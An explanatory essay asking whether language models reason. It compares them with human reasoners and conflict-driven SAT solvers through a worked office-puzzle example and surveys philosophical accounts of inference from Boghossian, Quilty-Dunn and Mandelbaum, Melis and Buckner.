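# Do language models reason if they reason differently from people and formal solvers?

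## The question and the three kinds of system

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, means drawing a conclusion from statements that support it. People do this, and programs called formal solvers have done a strict version of it since the 1950s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of the same problems correctly and often write out an argument on the way. Internally, they work very differently from a solver and in many respects differently from a person. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether to call what they do "reasoning".

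A small puzzle gives all three something to work on. Three statements are true of an office:

- If Ann is in the office, Bob is in the office.
- If Ann is in the office, Bob is not in the office.
- Ann or Cal is in the office.

Ann cannot be in, because then Bob would be both in the office and out of it. Since Ann or Cal is in, Cal must be in. Bob could be in or out, because both statements that mention him apply only if Ann is in.

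### Solvers and language models

A formal solver is a program that derives conclusions from statements in a logical language by fixed rules and search. Someone first has to translate the puzzle into that language. If A stands for "Ann is in the office", and B and C for the same claim about Bob and Cal, the three statements become A → B, A → ¬B and A ∨ C, where → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The rule modus ponens permits the step from "if P then Q" and P to Q. As Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a symbolic program applies this rule in the same way whatever P and Q are about. The solver would go through the same steps if the puzzle were about three valves in a chemical plant instead of three colleagues. Such steps are called content-independent because they depend only on the form of the premises.

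A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections with numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the surrounding text to each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One such run is called a forward pass. To produce a sentence, the software around the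 network picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts them so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), across a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The result, a base model, continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, and on human rankings of its outputs. No one writes modus ponens into the network at any stage. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts classical symbolic systems, which encode reasoning in explicit rules and logical operators, with language models, where reasoning emerges implicitly from training and researchers observe it mainly in the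 models' behaviour.

A model can answer the office puzzle at once, with "Cal" as the first word. It can also first write, "Suppose Ann is in. Then Bob is both in and not in, so Ann is out." This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and each word of it becomes part of the input to later forward passes. Researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just the request to "think step by step". Part of the reason is that a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. According to Millière and Buckner, some inherently serial problems can't be solved in a single forward pass but can be solved with a chain of thought.

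Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first, in 2024. The company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and gave it questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question the model produced 16 responses. A program then gave each response a reward r for a correct final answer and for keeping the chain of thought between the right tags, and compared it with the rest of its group:

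Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, and the four with the right answer each earn one point more than the others. Each correct response gets a value A of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. The general name for this scheme is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 2026).

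DeepSeek's researchers deliberately did not grade the intermediate steps, because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common where the text revisited an earlier step. The chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of conversational examples and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced the model's accuracy. The released model's chain of thought was thus shaped partly by what produced right answers and partly by what people like to read.

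Names like "chain of thought" and "reasoning model" imply more than the evidence shows. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University objects to such names in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). It grants that models often do better when they write intermediate tokens before answering, but denies that this shows the tokens are a record of thinking. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recalls a similar complaint from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott made fun of programmers for calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. "Chain of thought" is a useful label for a kind of text, and "reasoning model" for a kind of training, but both could apply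 to a model that doesn't reason in any sense a philosopher would accept.

### What is computed, by which procedure, in what material

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what counts as solving it. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the problem and what procedure it uses to solve it. The implementation level concerns the material that carries out the procedure, such as nerve cells or transistors.

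The computational level specifies the right answer to the office puzzle, but not how anybody finds it. Three people can each be in or out, which makes eight possible arrangements. The first two statements together rule out the four in which Ann is in. "Ann or Cal is in" rules out the two in which both are out, leaving two arrangements. A conclusion follows from the statements if it holds in both. Cal is in and Ann is out in both, but Bob is in the office in only one.

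A program might go through all eight arrangements one after another, while a person supposes that Ann is in, runs into the contradiction about Bob and drops the supposition. The two agree at the computational level, since both compute what follows from the three statements, and they would agree on any other puzzle of this sort if neither made mistakes. They differ at the algorithmic level because the person never considers most of the eight arrangements. They also differ at the implementation level because the program runs on silicon and the person uses a brain. If the person followed the program's procedure line by line with a pencil, they would differ only at the implementation level.

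Marr's *Vision* (1982) compares a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of the retina that he believed did roughly what the formula describes, and a silicon chip built to do the same. He wrote that the three are similar at the most general level of description. But he did not think the levels were fully independent, because the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware that runs it. Eight arrangements, for instance, are easy for a computer to handle but a lot for a person to hold in mind.

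Language models are unusual in that their lower levels are the better understood ones. As Keller and Eisenmann observe, engineers understand the hardware very well, and the matrix multiplications that turn input into output are exactly specified. But the procedure this arithmetic carries out when a model gets from the three statements to Cal is not written down anywhere. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares researchers in this position to psychologists, who have long had to infer mental procedures from response times and patterns of error.

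Even the computational level is less clear for a language model than for the solver. Ku and colleagues start from the training objective and define the problem a language model solves as predicting the next token. That description explains some odd results. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text, which matters for predicting text though not for counting. But Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from the pretraining objective that a model does nothing except predict tokens. The inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does, and it ignores later training, which rewards other things. To predict the word after "so the person in the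 office must be" well, a model has to get the puzzle right, and the objective alone does not specify how it does so.

### Right answers without ability, and ability without right answers

Psychologists and linguists separate competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms so that they also apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly.

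A system can answer the office puzzle correctly without working it out. If it always gives the name that appears last, it will say "Cal", which is correct. But if the third statement is reworded as "Cal or Ann is in the office", which means the same, the system will wrongly say "Ann". A model might also have been trained on text that contained the puzzle and its solution. Both possibilities are plausible. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models scoring well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

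Failure can mislead just as much. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that people who can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. Few would conclude from this that they don't know what an even number is. Language models often fail because of the form of the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". In one version they asked the model which sentence was better English. In the other they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. The second method gave different and often better results, which suggests that some models were sensitive to the grammar but had trouble with the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about base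 models, which may give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one even when they can't answer in the required format.

Performance can also depend on whether a system can write out intermediate steps. A student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it with pen and paper, and a model that gets the office puzzle wrong when it answers in one word may get it right after a chain of thought. It is debatable whether the paper is part of the student's ability or only helps her use it. The question is harder for models, because much of their sequential work can take place in the chain of thought. A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether a system reasons. Testing a model on reworded versions of a puzzle can reveal that it used a shortcut, and sometimes examining what happens inside the network can too.

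### Two questions

Suppose a model names Cal, rules out Ann, leaves Bob open, and does as well on many reworded and altered versions of the problem. Suppose also that its mechanism, the parts and steps inside it that produce the answer, differs from a person's and from a solver's. The question is whether this model reasons.

Whether a language model reasons is a separate question from whether it reasons as people do. To answer the first, we need a standard for what reasoning is and evidence about whether the model meets it. To answer the second, we need to compare two mechanisms, mostly at Marr's algorithmic level, and the answer may well be a matter of degree. Millière and Rathkopf use addition to illustrate this kind of distinction. A system that only looks up memorised sums in a table cannot add, because it has no answer for a pair of numbers that isn't in the table. A network that has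 learned a general algorithm for addition could count as competent even if no human has ever added that way.

So a model could reason without reasoning as we do. This leaves open how demanding the standard for reasoning should be, and the standard may include requirements on the mechanism. Some philosophers hold that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. If they are right, a model that does not do this does not reason, however many office puzzles it solves. It would fail because it lacks that feature, and a person who lacked it would fail by the same standard. Resembling people does not guarantee reasoning either, since people sometimes get things right without reasoning. Someone who answers "Cal" because it was the last name on the page has not worked out who is in the office, and a model that did the same would closely resemble that person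 without having reasoned.

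## What counts as reasoning

Philosophers usually start defining reasoning with inference, the single step from premises to a conclusion. (Engineers also use "inference" as a technical term for running a trained model.) Their definitions differ mainly in how much they require of whoever takes the step. Under the most demanding definitions, a thinker must appreciate that the premises support the conclusion, while under the least demanding, a lioness who judges that this is a good moment to attack a giraffe is already inferring.

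### The taking condition

Boghossian (2012) gives a simple example in *What is inference?*. Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and she concludes that the streets are wet. Inferring this takes more than thinking the conclusion after the premises, since thoughts follow one another for all sorts of reasons. It also takes more than the premises causing the conclusion. In a habitual depressive, the thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the depressive hasn't inferred the second thought from the first, however direct the cause.

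According to Boghossian, the depressive fails to infer because he does not take the fact that he is having fun to support the claim about suffering. Under Boghossian's taking condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes the premises to support it and draws it for that reason. She may be wrong about the support, since otherwise nobody could reason badly. The condition reflects his view that reasoning is something a person does to find out what follows from her beliefs, not a process that merely runs inside her.

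He thinks the condition also explains two other facts. If you point out to a mathematician that her conclusion doesn't strictly follow from her premises, she should worry, but a scientist may simply reply that the evidence makes the conclusion likely. The difference seems to be the kind of support each takes the premises to give. The condition also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Even if the theorem follows from them, an ordinary person can't see this without a proof, and so can't take the axioms to support it.

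In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) asks which of the things people call inference belong together. He gives three features of the notion that matters for the theory of knowledge. The thinker makes the premises her reason for the conclusion, other people can assess that reason as good or bad, and they can hold her responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Responsibility requires control, which is why nobody blames a person for bad digestion. Boghossian therefore includes quick human inferences and those of children, but excludes the unconscious processing of the visual system. He finds it hard to see how animals could qualify, because he doubts that they could have done otherwise.

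Boghossian excludes computers in a single sentence, because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This is a weak argument if the question is whether machines reason at all. Boghossian says that he is stipulating his notion of inference, and he grants that a looser notion may well fit what we call inference in animals and machines. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes in the earlier paper, gives a more informative reason for excluding a robot. Pettit's robot moves from belief to belief, but it can't ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and then use the answer to guide what it believes. Another machine might be able to do this.

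Children are the hardest case for the taking condition. In one example, two children, Luke and Drew, are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of a premise, or of one belief justifying another. Boghossian answered in 2018 that taking can be tacit. People learning to use an iPhone follow the instructions consciously at first. Later they can use it while thinking about something else, but their grasp of the instructions still guides them. He conjectured that children acquire the concept of "following from" at around three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality, but admitted that he did not know the empirical research on this.

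Other critics doubt that taking is what makes a step an inference. Broome (2012) argues that someone who intends an end and comes to intend the means to it is reasoning, but not because they take one proposition to support another. Boghossian can reply that he set practical reasoning aside from the start, but then practical and theoretical reasoning have less in common than one would expect. Smithies objects in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference.

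### The tortoise's regress

The best-known difficulty comes from Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise in 1895. The last step of the office puzzle can illustrate it. Someone believes these two things and is about to conclude that Cal is in:

1. Ann or Cal is in the office.
2. Ann is not in the office.

Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief. Then she also needs this one:

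3. If 1 and 2 are true, Cal is in the office.

Now she has three beliefs. To conclude from them that Cal is in the office, she has to take all three together to support that conclusion, and for that she needs a fourth belief, that if 1, 2 and 3 are true, Cal is in the office. By the same reasoning she then needs a fifth, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. Carroll's tortoise grants Achilles every statement of this kind and then asks for the next one.

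Boghossian objects that treating statement 3 as a background belief rather than a premise, though an obvious response, only hides the problem. A conclusion rests on its premises and not on background beliefs, but the definition was meant to explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on a belief.

Boghossian also rejects the suggestion that taking requires no belief, only that the thinker would cite the premises if asked why she believes the conclusion. What she would say may be very good evidence of her reason, but it can't make it true that this reason moved her at the time.

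Boghossian is more sympathetic to the idea that inferring is following a rule such as modus ponens. Someone who follows a rule treats one thing as a reason for another, so this account seems to explain taking without a further assumption. But to follow a rule of answering emails immediately, a person has to know what the rule requires, notice that an email has arrived and infer that she must answer now. If inferring requires following a rule and following a rule requires inferring, no one can start doing either. Treating rule-following as just a disposition to behave in line with the rule would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't distinguish the thinker from the depressive, who also has a disposition to go from one thought to another. In 2012 Boghossian concluded that we should treat rule-following as a basic notion that can't be analyzed further. He added that this makes it hard to see what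 natural process inference could be.

By 2018 Boghossian was more optimistic and split the regress into two problems. The first is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion without first inferring that they do. He answers that she has an intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too. The second is how this intuition leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. He compares this to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention is general, but it controls each stroke without any inference during the rally.

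Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, doubts that intuitions stop the regress. He follows Eric Marcus, who argued that accepting the link between premises and conclusion is enough to start the regress, even if the link isn't added as a premise. If an inference needs something to justify it, and that something is an intuition, then the intuition needs justification too.

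Melis therefore looks for an unreflective kind of taking, which involves no attitude to any proposition about support. Seen from outside, it consists of dispositions that help a thinker keep an accurate and coherent picture of the world. A thinker with these dispositions doesn't draw the same conclusion from just any premises, and she gives up a conclusion when she learns that a premise was false. From the inside, it consists of a feeling that the step is right or wrong, an idea Melis takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In one kind of experiment, people and animals learn to pick one symbol for a dense pattern of dots and another for a sparse pattern. They get a reward if they are right and a time-out if they are wrong. When the experimenters add a symbol for skipping a trial, the subjects use it mostly in borderline cases. Melis thinks that a feeling of uncertainty explains this better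 than a thought about their own thinking. A similar feeling could guide inference in a creature that has no concept of support.

Melis's main example is great apes. Josep Call showed apes two empty cups, then hid a reward in one of them behind a screen so that the apes could not see which. He then removed the screen, showed them that one cup was empty and let them choose. Many apes picked the other cup at once. Their behavior looks like the step about Ann and Cal, in which ruling out one of two options leaves the other. Melis accepts that the apes may have done this by updating a mental picture, without representing "or" and "not". He regards it as inference in either case, since the apes accept one thing because of their evidence for another.

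His proposal counts Luke and the apes as reasoners and avoids the regress, but feelings of rightness are a poor guide to logic. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that these feelings depend more on how plausible a conclusion is than on whether it follows. Many people are probably as confident in the fallacy "if it rained, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it rained" as in the valid version. Melis answers that feelings only have to be roughly right in simple cases and can improve with practice. Another problem is that the depressive's gloomy thought may feel just as right to him. If it does, the dispositions must separate him from someone who infers, and the feeling adds little to the definition.

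Wright (2012) concludes, more radically, that philosophers should drop the taking condition, and defends this by comparing inference with rational action. Melis warns that anyone who drops it must still explain why inferring feels like something we do rather than something that happens to us.

### Bare inferential transitions

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that people can make the basic kind of inference without noticing it. They start from psychology and ask what distinguishes inference from other ways in which one thought leads to another. Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice the front door open and shut. A moment later, you believe that your roommate is home. Normally it's your nosy landlord who comes in, but you know that he is abroad this week. A simple association would have brought the landlord to mind, so you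 have probably inferred that it was your roommate, without being aware of doing so.

In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. They then saw p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they weren't aware of it. This made them readier to respond to q, but flashing q did not make them readier to respond to p. The result fits modus ponens, which leads from p to q and not from q to p. It is not conclusive, because an association can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, note that "mango" makes people think of "fruit" more than "fruit" makes them think of "mango".

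A bare inferential transition, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define it, is a step from one mental state to another that meets three conditions:

- Both states are discursive, which means that they have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into meaningful parts in some ways and not in others. A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere, and every piece still shows some of the scene.
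- The system has a rule built into its architecture. The starting state fits the "if" part of the rule and the resulting state fits the "then" part, in both cases because of how their parts are arranged. Apart from logical words such as "if" and "not", it makes no difference what the parts mean.
- No other factor intervenes and brings about the step.

A rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, whenever the system is in a state that fits the rule's "if" part, it goes on to produce a state that fits the "then" part. The rule need not be written down anywhere in the system. If every rule had to be written down, the system would need a further rule for applying each one, and Carroll's regress would return.

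The qualification "other things being equal" matters because real minds often break logical rules. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a mind can have a rule built in even if only a small percentage of its steps conform to it. A system can also regularly conform to a rule it does not have. Whether an exception counts against a built-in rule depends on its cause. Exceptions are performance errors if another system interrupts or if the cause lies at a lower level, such as a memory shortage or brain injury. If a blow to the head makes someone conclude from two ordinary premises that Bob Dylan is Jesus, the blow explains the step, and the step shouldn't count as one of her rules of inference. But if she could refuse a conclusion simply because she disliked its consequences, the rule would not be built in, since beliefs and desires can't switch off the mind's architecture.

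So someone who often gets the office puzzle wrong because she loses track of a statement may have the right rule, and a program that always gives the last name may lack it despite a perfect score. This makes the definition difficult to apply, because we can't tell whether a system has a rule by counting its right answers unless we also know what causes the wrong ones. An ingenious theorist could credit a system with almost any rule and dismiss the exceptions as errors. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum limit this by requiring an independent cause for each error, and they accept that some indeterminacy may remain.

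Their hardest case is the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". It looks like an inference, but its form is only "x is F, so x is G", and a mind that followed that rule would conclude that anything with one property has every other property. They reply that the thinker either also uses the thought "if something is red, it is coloured", which makes the step an ordinary case of modus ponens, or has an association between "red" and "coloured" that merely feels like an inference. They say this can be tested, because repeated experience of one thing without the other should weaken an association. But this example would be awkward to test, because nobody meets red things without colour.

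Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat taking the premises to support the conclusion as an addition to the basic inferential step. A logician who has convinced herself that modus ponens is invalid would still make inferences of that form, but she would not endorse them. Most people would, in the sense that they are disposed to think "the apple is red, therefore it is coloured", where "therefore" represents one fact as supporting another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call steps that a person is disposed to endorse rich inferential transitions, and they hold that these need not be conscious either.

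### Content-specific and content-independent steps

The problem with red apples raises the more general question of whether a step has to be independent of its subject matter to count as reasoning. Shea's distinction between two styles of computation helps to answer it. In a content-specific computation, a step is good only because of what its particular representations are about. A content-independent computation works like the solver's use of modus ponens.

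Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a system that would make the first sort of step, using a built-in routine that takes it from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The routine follows a rule, and if experience can't weaken it, it isn't an association. But it works only for rain and streets. Boghossian gives an example of the other sort from physics. If something is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, it has no Cauchy surface; this is a Malament–Hogarth space-time; so it has no Cauchy surface. A reader who has never heard of either can draw the conclusion with confidence. Boghossian adds that people plainly don't learn the inference about space-times separately from the one about rain, which suggests that they have something general that covers both.

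Content-independent steps are an attractive standard because they explain how a thinker can deal with an unfamiliar subject. Someone who has never heard of Ann, Bob or Cal can easily solve the office puzzle. But requiring all reasoning to use only such steps would rule out inferring directly that something is coloured because it is red. It would probably also rule out much expert judgement, where the expert knows what one fact means for another without going through a general rule. Shea himself thinks that human reasoning uses both kinds of step. A more plausible requirement is that a reasoner be capable of some content-independent steps, though even this might exclude most animals. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models have internal circuits for such steps.

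The contrast is also not quite the same as the one between association and inference. The rain routine is content-specific but isn't an association, and according to Gottlieb and colleagues, Shea has doubts about separating associations sharply from steps that follow formal rules.

### Buckner's lower bound

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who works on animal minds and artificial neural networks, wanted to know the least a creature can do and still count as inferring. He thought that definitions in terms of taking or logical rules fail for animals and for infants who can't yet speak. Gottlieb and colleagues compare his account with those of Boghossian and of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. They report that he sets the minimum at a judgement of similarity. The creature judges that its present situation is of a certain kind because that situation resembles earlier ones, and it acts on the judgement.

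Buckner's example is a population of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but these lions have learned that they can attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed, where it can't kick. A giraffe is therefore an ambiguous cue for a lioness. She compares the scene with her past experience, judges that it is the safe kind and attacks. Her action depends on whether she sees the giraffe as prey or as a threat, and Buckner thinks this captures what is right about the taking condition without requiring any thought about support.

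In a variation by Gottlieb and colleagues, a storm has left a layer of sand slightly too thin to hold the giraffe's legs. The lioness can't see the difference, attacks and gets kicked in the head. Her inference was bad, but it still counts as an inference, so the account allows for error.

Buckner's main problem is at the bottom of the scale. In Hilary Kornblith's example, a frog sucks up a lead pellet that someone rolls past it, presumably because the pellet looks like a fly, and then does the same with a second and a third. The frog also responds to a similarity, but hardly anyone would say that it infers. The lioness differs from the frog because she has learned to read the same cue differently in different places. Such flexibility comes in degrees, so it is hard to say where inference begins. That doesn't bother Buckner, who regards inference as a refined form of association and rejects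 a sharp line between them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that association and inference are different kinds of process, so refining an association does not turn it into an inference. Much of the dispute over whether language models only associate depends on which of these views is right.

### Holding the conclusion because of the premises

These philosophers agree that the reasoner must hold the conclusion because of the premises. Epistemologists call this the basing requirement. Someone can easily have good premises and a true conclusion without meeting it. In an example Melis adapts from Errol Lord, Sam correctly believes that Barcelona won today. Barcelona were playing Real Madrid, so this is an excellent reason to believe that Real Madrid lost, and Sam does come to believe it. But she detests Real Madrid and would have concluded that they lost from almost anything she heard, so it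 is an accident that she drew a conclusion her premise supports.

A causal connection between two beliefs isn't enough to make one an inference from the other. Boghossian borrows a case from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Aline and is so startled that he drops his coffee. It stains his shirt, and he believes that his shirt is stained. His belief that he saw Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. The cause has to work in the right way, and each account describes that way differently. For Boghossian, the thinker must draw the conclusion because he takes the premises to support it. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a built-in rule must lead to the conclusion with nothing else intervening. For Buckner, the lioness must act because of the resemblance to past cases.

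Melis gives two tests that an observer could use to check whether a thinker holds a conclusion because of her premises. First, she would not have drawn the conclusion from premises that gave it no reasonable support. Second, if she later finds reason to reject a premise, she gives up the conclusion unless she has other grounds for it. Sam fails the first test. Melis requires only reasonable support, not actual support, because people who commit honest fallacies are still reasoning.

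The same test works on the office puzzle. If we remove the statement that Ann or Cal is in the office, someone who reasoned her way to Cal should stop believing that he is in, while someone who chose him because she liked his name will keep believing it. A formal solver passes the test because it can no longer derive that Cal is in without that statement. But a philosopher who defines inference as a movement between beliefs will need to know whether the solver has beliefs before calling the derivation an inference.

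| | Takes the premises to support the conclusion | Follows a built-in logical rule | Takes content-independent steps | Judges by similarity to past cases | Reaches the conclusion because of the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person reflecting** | Yes | Yes, when the step depends on logical form | Yes, along with content-specific ones | Sometimes | Yes, unless the real cause lies elsewhere |
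| **Person inferring without noticing** | Tacitly, if she is aware of the premises; not if they stay unconscious | Yes, in the roommate case | Yes, if the rule is logical | Sometimes | Yes, if the belief would go when a premise goes |
| **Animal** | No, if taking requires control; yes, if dispositions and a feeling of rightness are enough | Unknown; it would need sentence-like representations | Unknown; apes may pass the cup test without "or" and "not" | Yes, in the lioness's case | Yes, if it responds to changes in the evidence |
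| **Formal solver** | No | Yes, if its formulas count as mental states | Yes | No | Yes, in the causal sense |
| **Language model: facts still to be established** | Whether it can check if its premises support its conclusion, and whether the check changes its answer | Whether its internal states have sentence-like parts, whether a logical rule governs the steps between them, and what causes its errors | Whether the same internal steps occur when the subject matter changes | Whether it reads the same cue differently in different contexts, including new ones | Whether a change to a premise, in the text or inside the network, changes the conclusion as it should |

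## How a formal solver reaches a conclusion

A formal solver is the easiest of the three systems to describe, because programmers wrote down every rule it follows. The usual solver for puzzles like the one about the office is a conflict-driven SAT (satisfiability) solver. Given a set of statements, it looks for an arrangement that makes all of them true, or proves that none exists. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah proposed the conflict-driven method in 1996, building on a search procedure from the early 1960s.

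### Solving the office puzzle

The solver needs the premises as clauses. A clause is a list of simple claims, or their negations, joined by "or". "If Ann is in, Bob is in" excludes only the case where Ann is in and Bob is out, so it becomes "Ann is out or Bob is in". The whole puzzle looks like this:

1. ¬A ∨ B
2. ¬A ∨ ¬B
3. A ∨ C

At first, each clause can be satisfied in more than one way, so the solver has to guess. Suppose it sets A to true. Clause 1 can now hold only if B is true, so the solver sets B to true. Setting a variable to the only value that can still satisfy a clause is called unit propagation. But clause 2 can now hold only if B is false, so there is a conflict.

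The solver traces the conflict back to clauses 1 and 2 and combines them. Clause 2 requires A to be false if B is true, and clause 1 requires A to be false if B is false, so A must be false either way. Logicians call this way of combining two clauses resolution. The solver adds the result, ¬A, to its list as a learned clause. A guess led the solver to this clause, but the clause follows from clauses 1 and 2 alone. The solver then undoes the guess and everything that followed from it. Since A is false, C must be true for clause 3 to hold. B can have either value, so the solver picks one and stops.

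Learning clauses saves work in larger problems. Suppose the puzzle also had statements about Dora and Eve, and the solver had guessed that both were in before it guessed about Ann. A simple search would reverse only the last guess. If it later had to change its guess about Eve, it would try Ann again and run into the same conflict. A conflict-driven solver has learned ¬A, which doesn't involve Dora or Eve, so it jumps back past both guesses and never tries Ann again.

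Finding an arrangement with Cal in the office doesn't prove that he must be there. To test this, a user adds the opposite claim, ¬C, and runs the solver again. Clause 3 now requires A, clause 1 requires B, and clause 2 fails with no guess left to undo. No arrangement without Cal is possible, so C follows. The same test shows that nothing follows about Bob, because the clauses have a solution whether the user adds B or ¬B.

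### Soundness, completeness and certificates

A solver is sound if a conclusion follows whenever the solver answers "follows". It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it answers "follows" for every conclusion that does follow. Neither property is much use alone, because a program could be sound by always answering "doesn't follow", or complete by always answering "follows".

The conflict-driven method is sound and complete, because each learned clause follows from earlier ones and the search can't overlook an arrangement. Its guesses affect only how long the search takes. Completeness is a weaker guarantee in richer logical languages, such as those that can express claims about all numbers. There, a complete program will find a proof if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

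These guarantees apply to the method, but a program that implements it may still contain bugs. Many solvers therefore also produce a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check, so a user who has the certificate needs to trust only the checker. If the solver finds an arrangement, that arrangement is the certificate. If there is none, the certificate lists the learned clauses in order, and the checker confirms that each follows from what came before.

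The second kind of certificate can be far harder to get. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could add up its length, but the proof that no shorter route exists wasn't finished until May 2004 and took the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

A certificate does not show that the premises are true. If Ann is in fact at her desk and Bob is at home, the first statement is false, but a sound solver will still derive that Ann is out.

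### The price of the guarantees

Each additional person doubles the number of arrangements, so a hundred people give about 10³⁰. Conflict-driven solvers skip most of these arrangements, and engineers use such solvers on very large formulas. But no known method is fast on every formula. The office puzzle belongs to an easy class of problems because each of its clauses lists only two claims. With three claims per clause, the problem is called 3-SAT and is hard in general.

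Until recently most computer scientists believed that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made this precise in 1999 as the exponential time hypothesis. It holds that, for some fixed number c above zero, every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof that one of its models had produced, and Anthropic followed with another. Both papers give an algorithm that runs in time

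2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no fixed c is small enough for the hypothesis to hold. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) accept the disproofs and return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. In terms of variables, the weaker hypothesis is that no program solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this hypothesis or settle the more famous question of whether an algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

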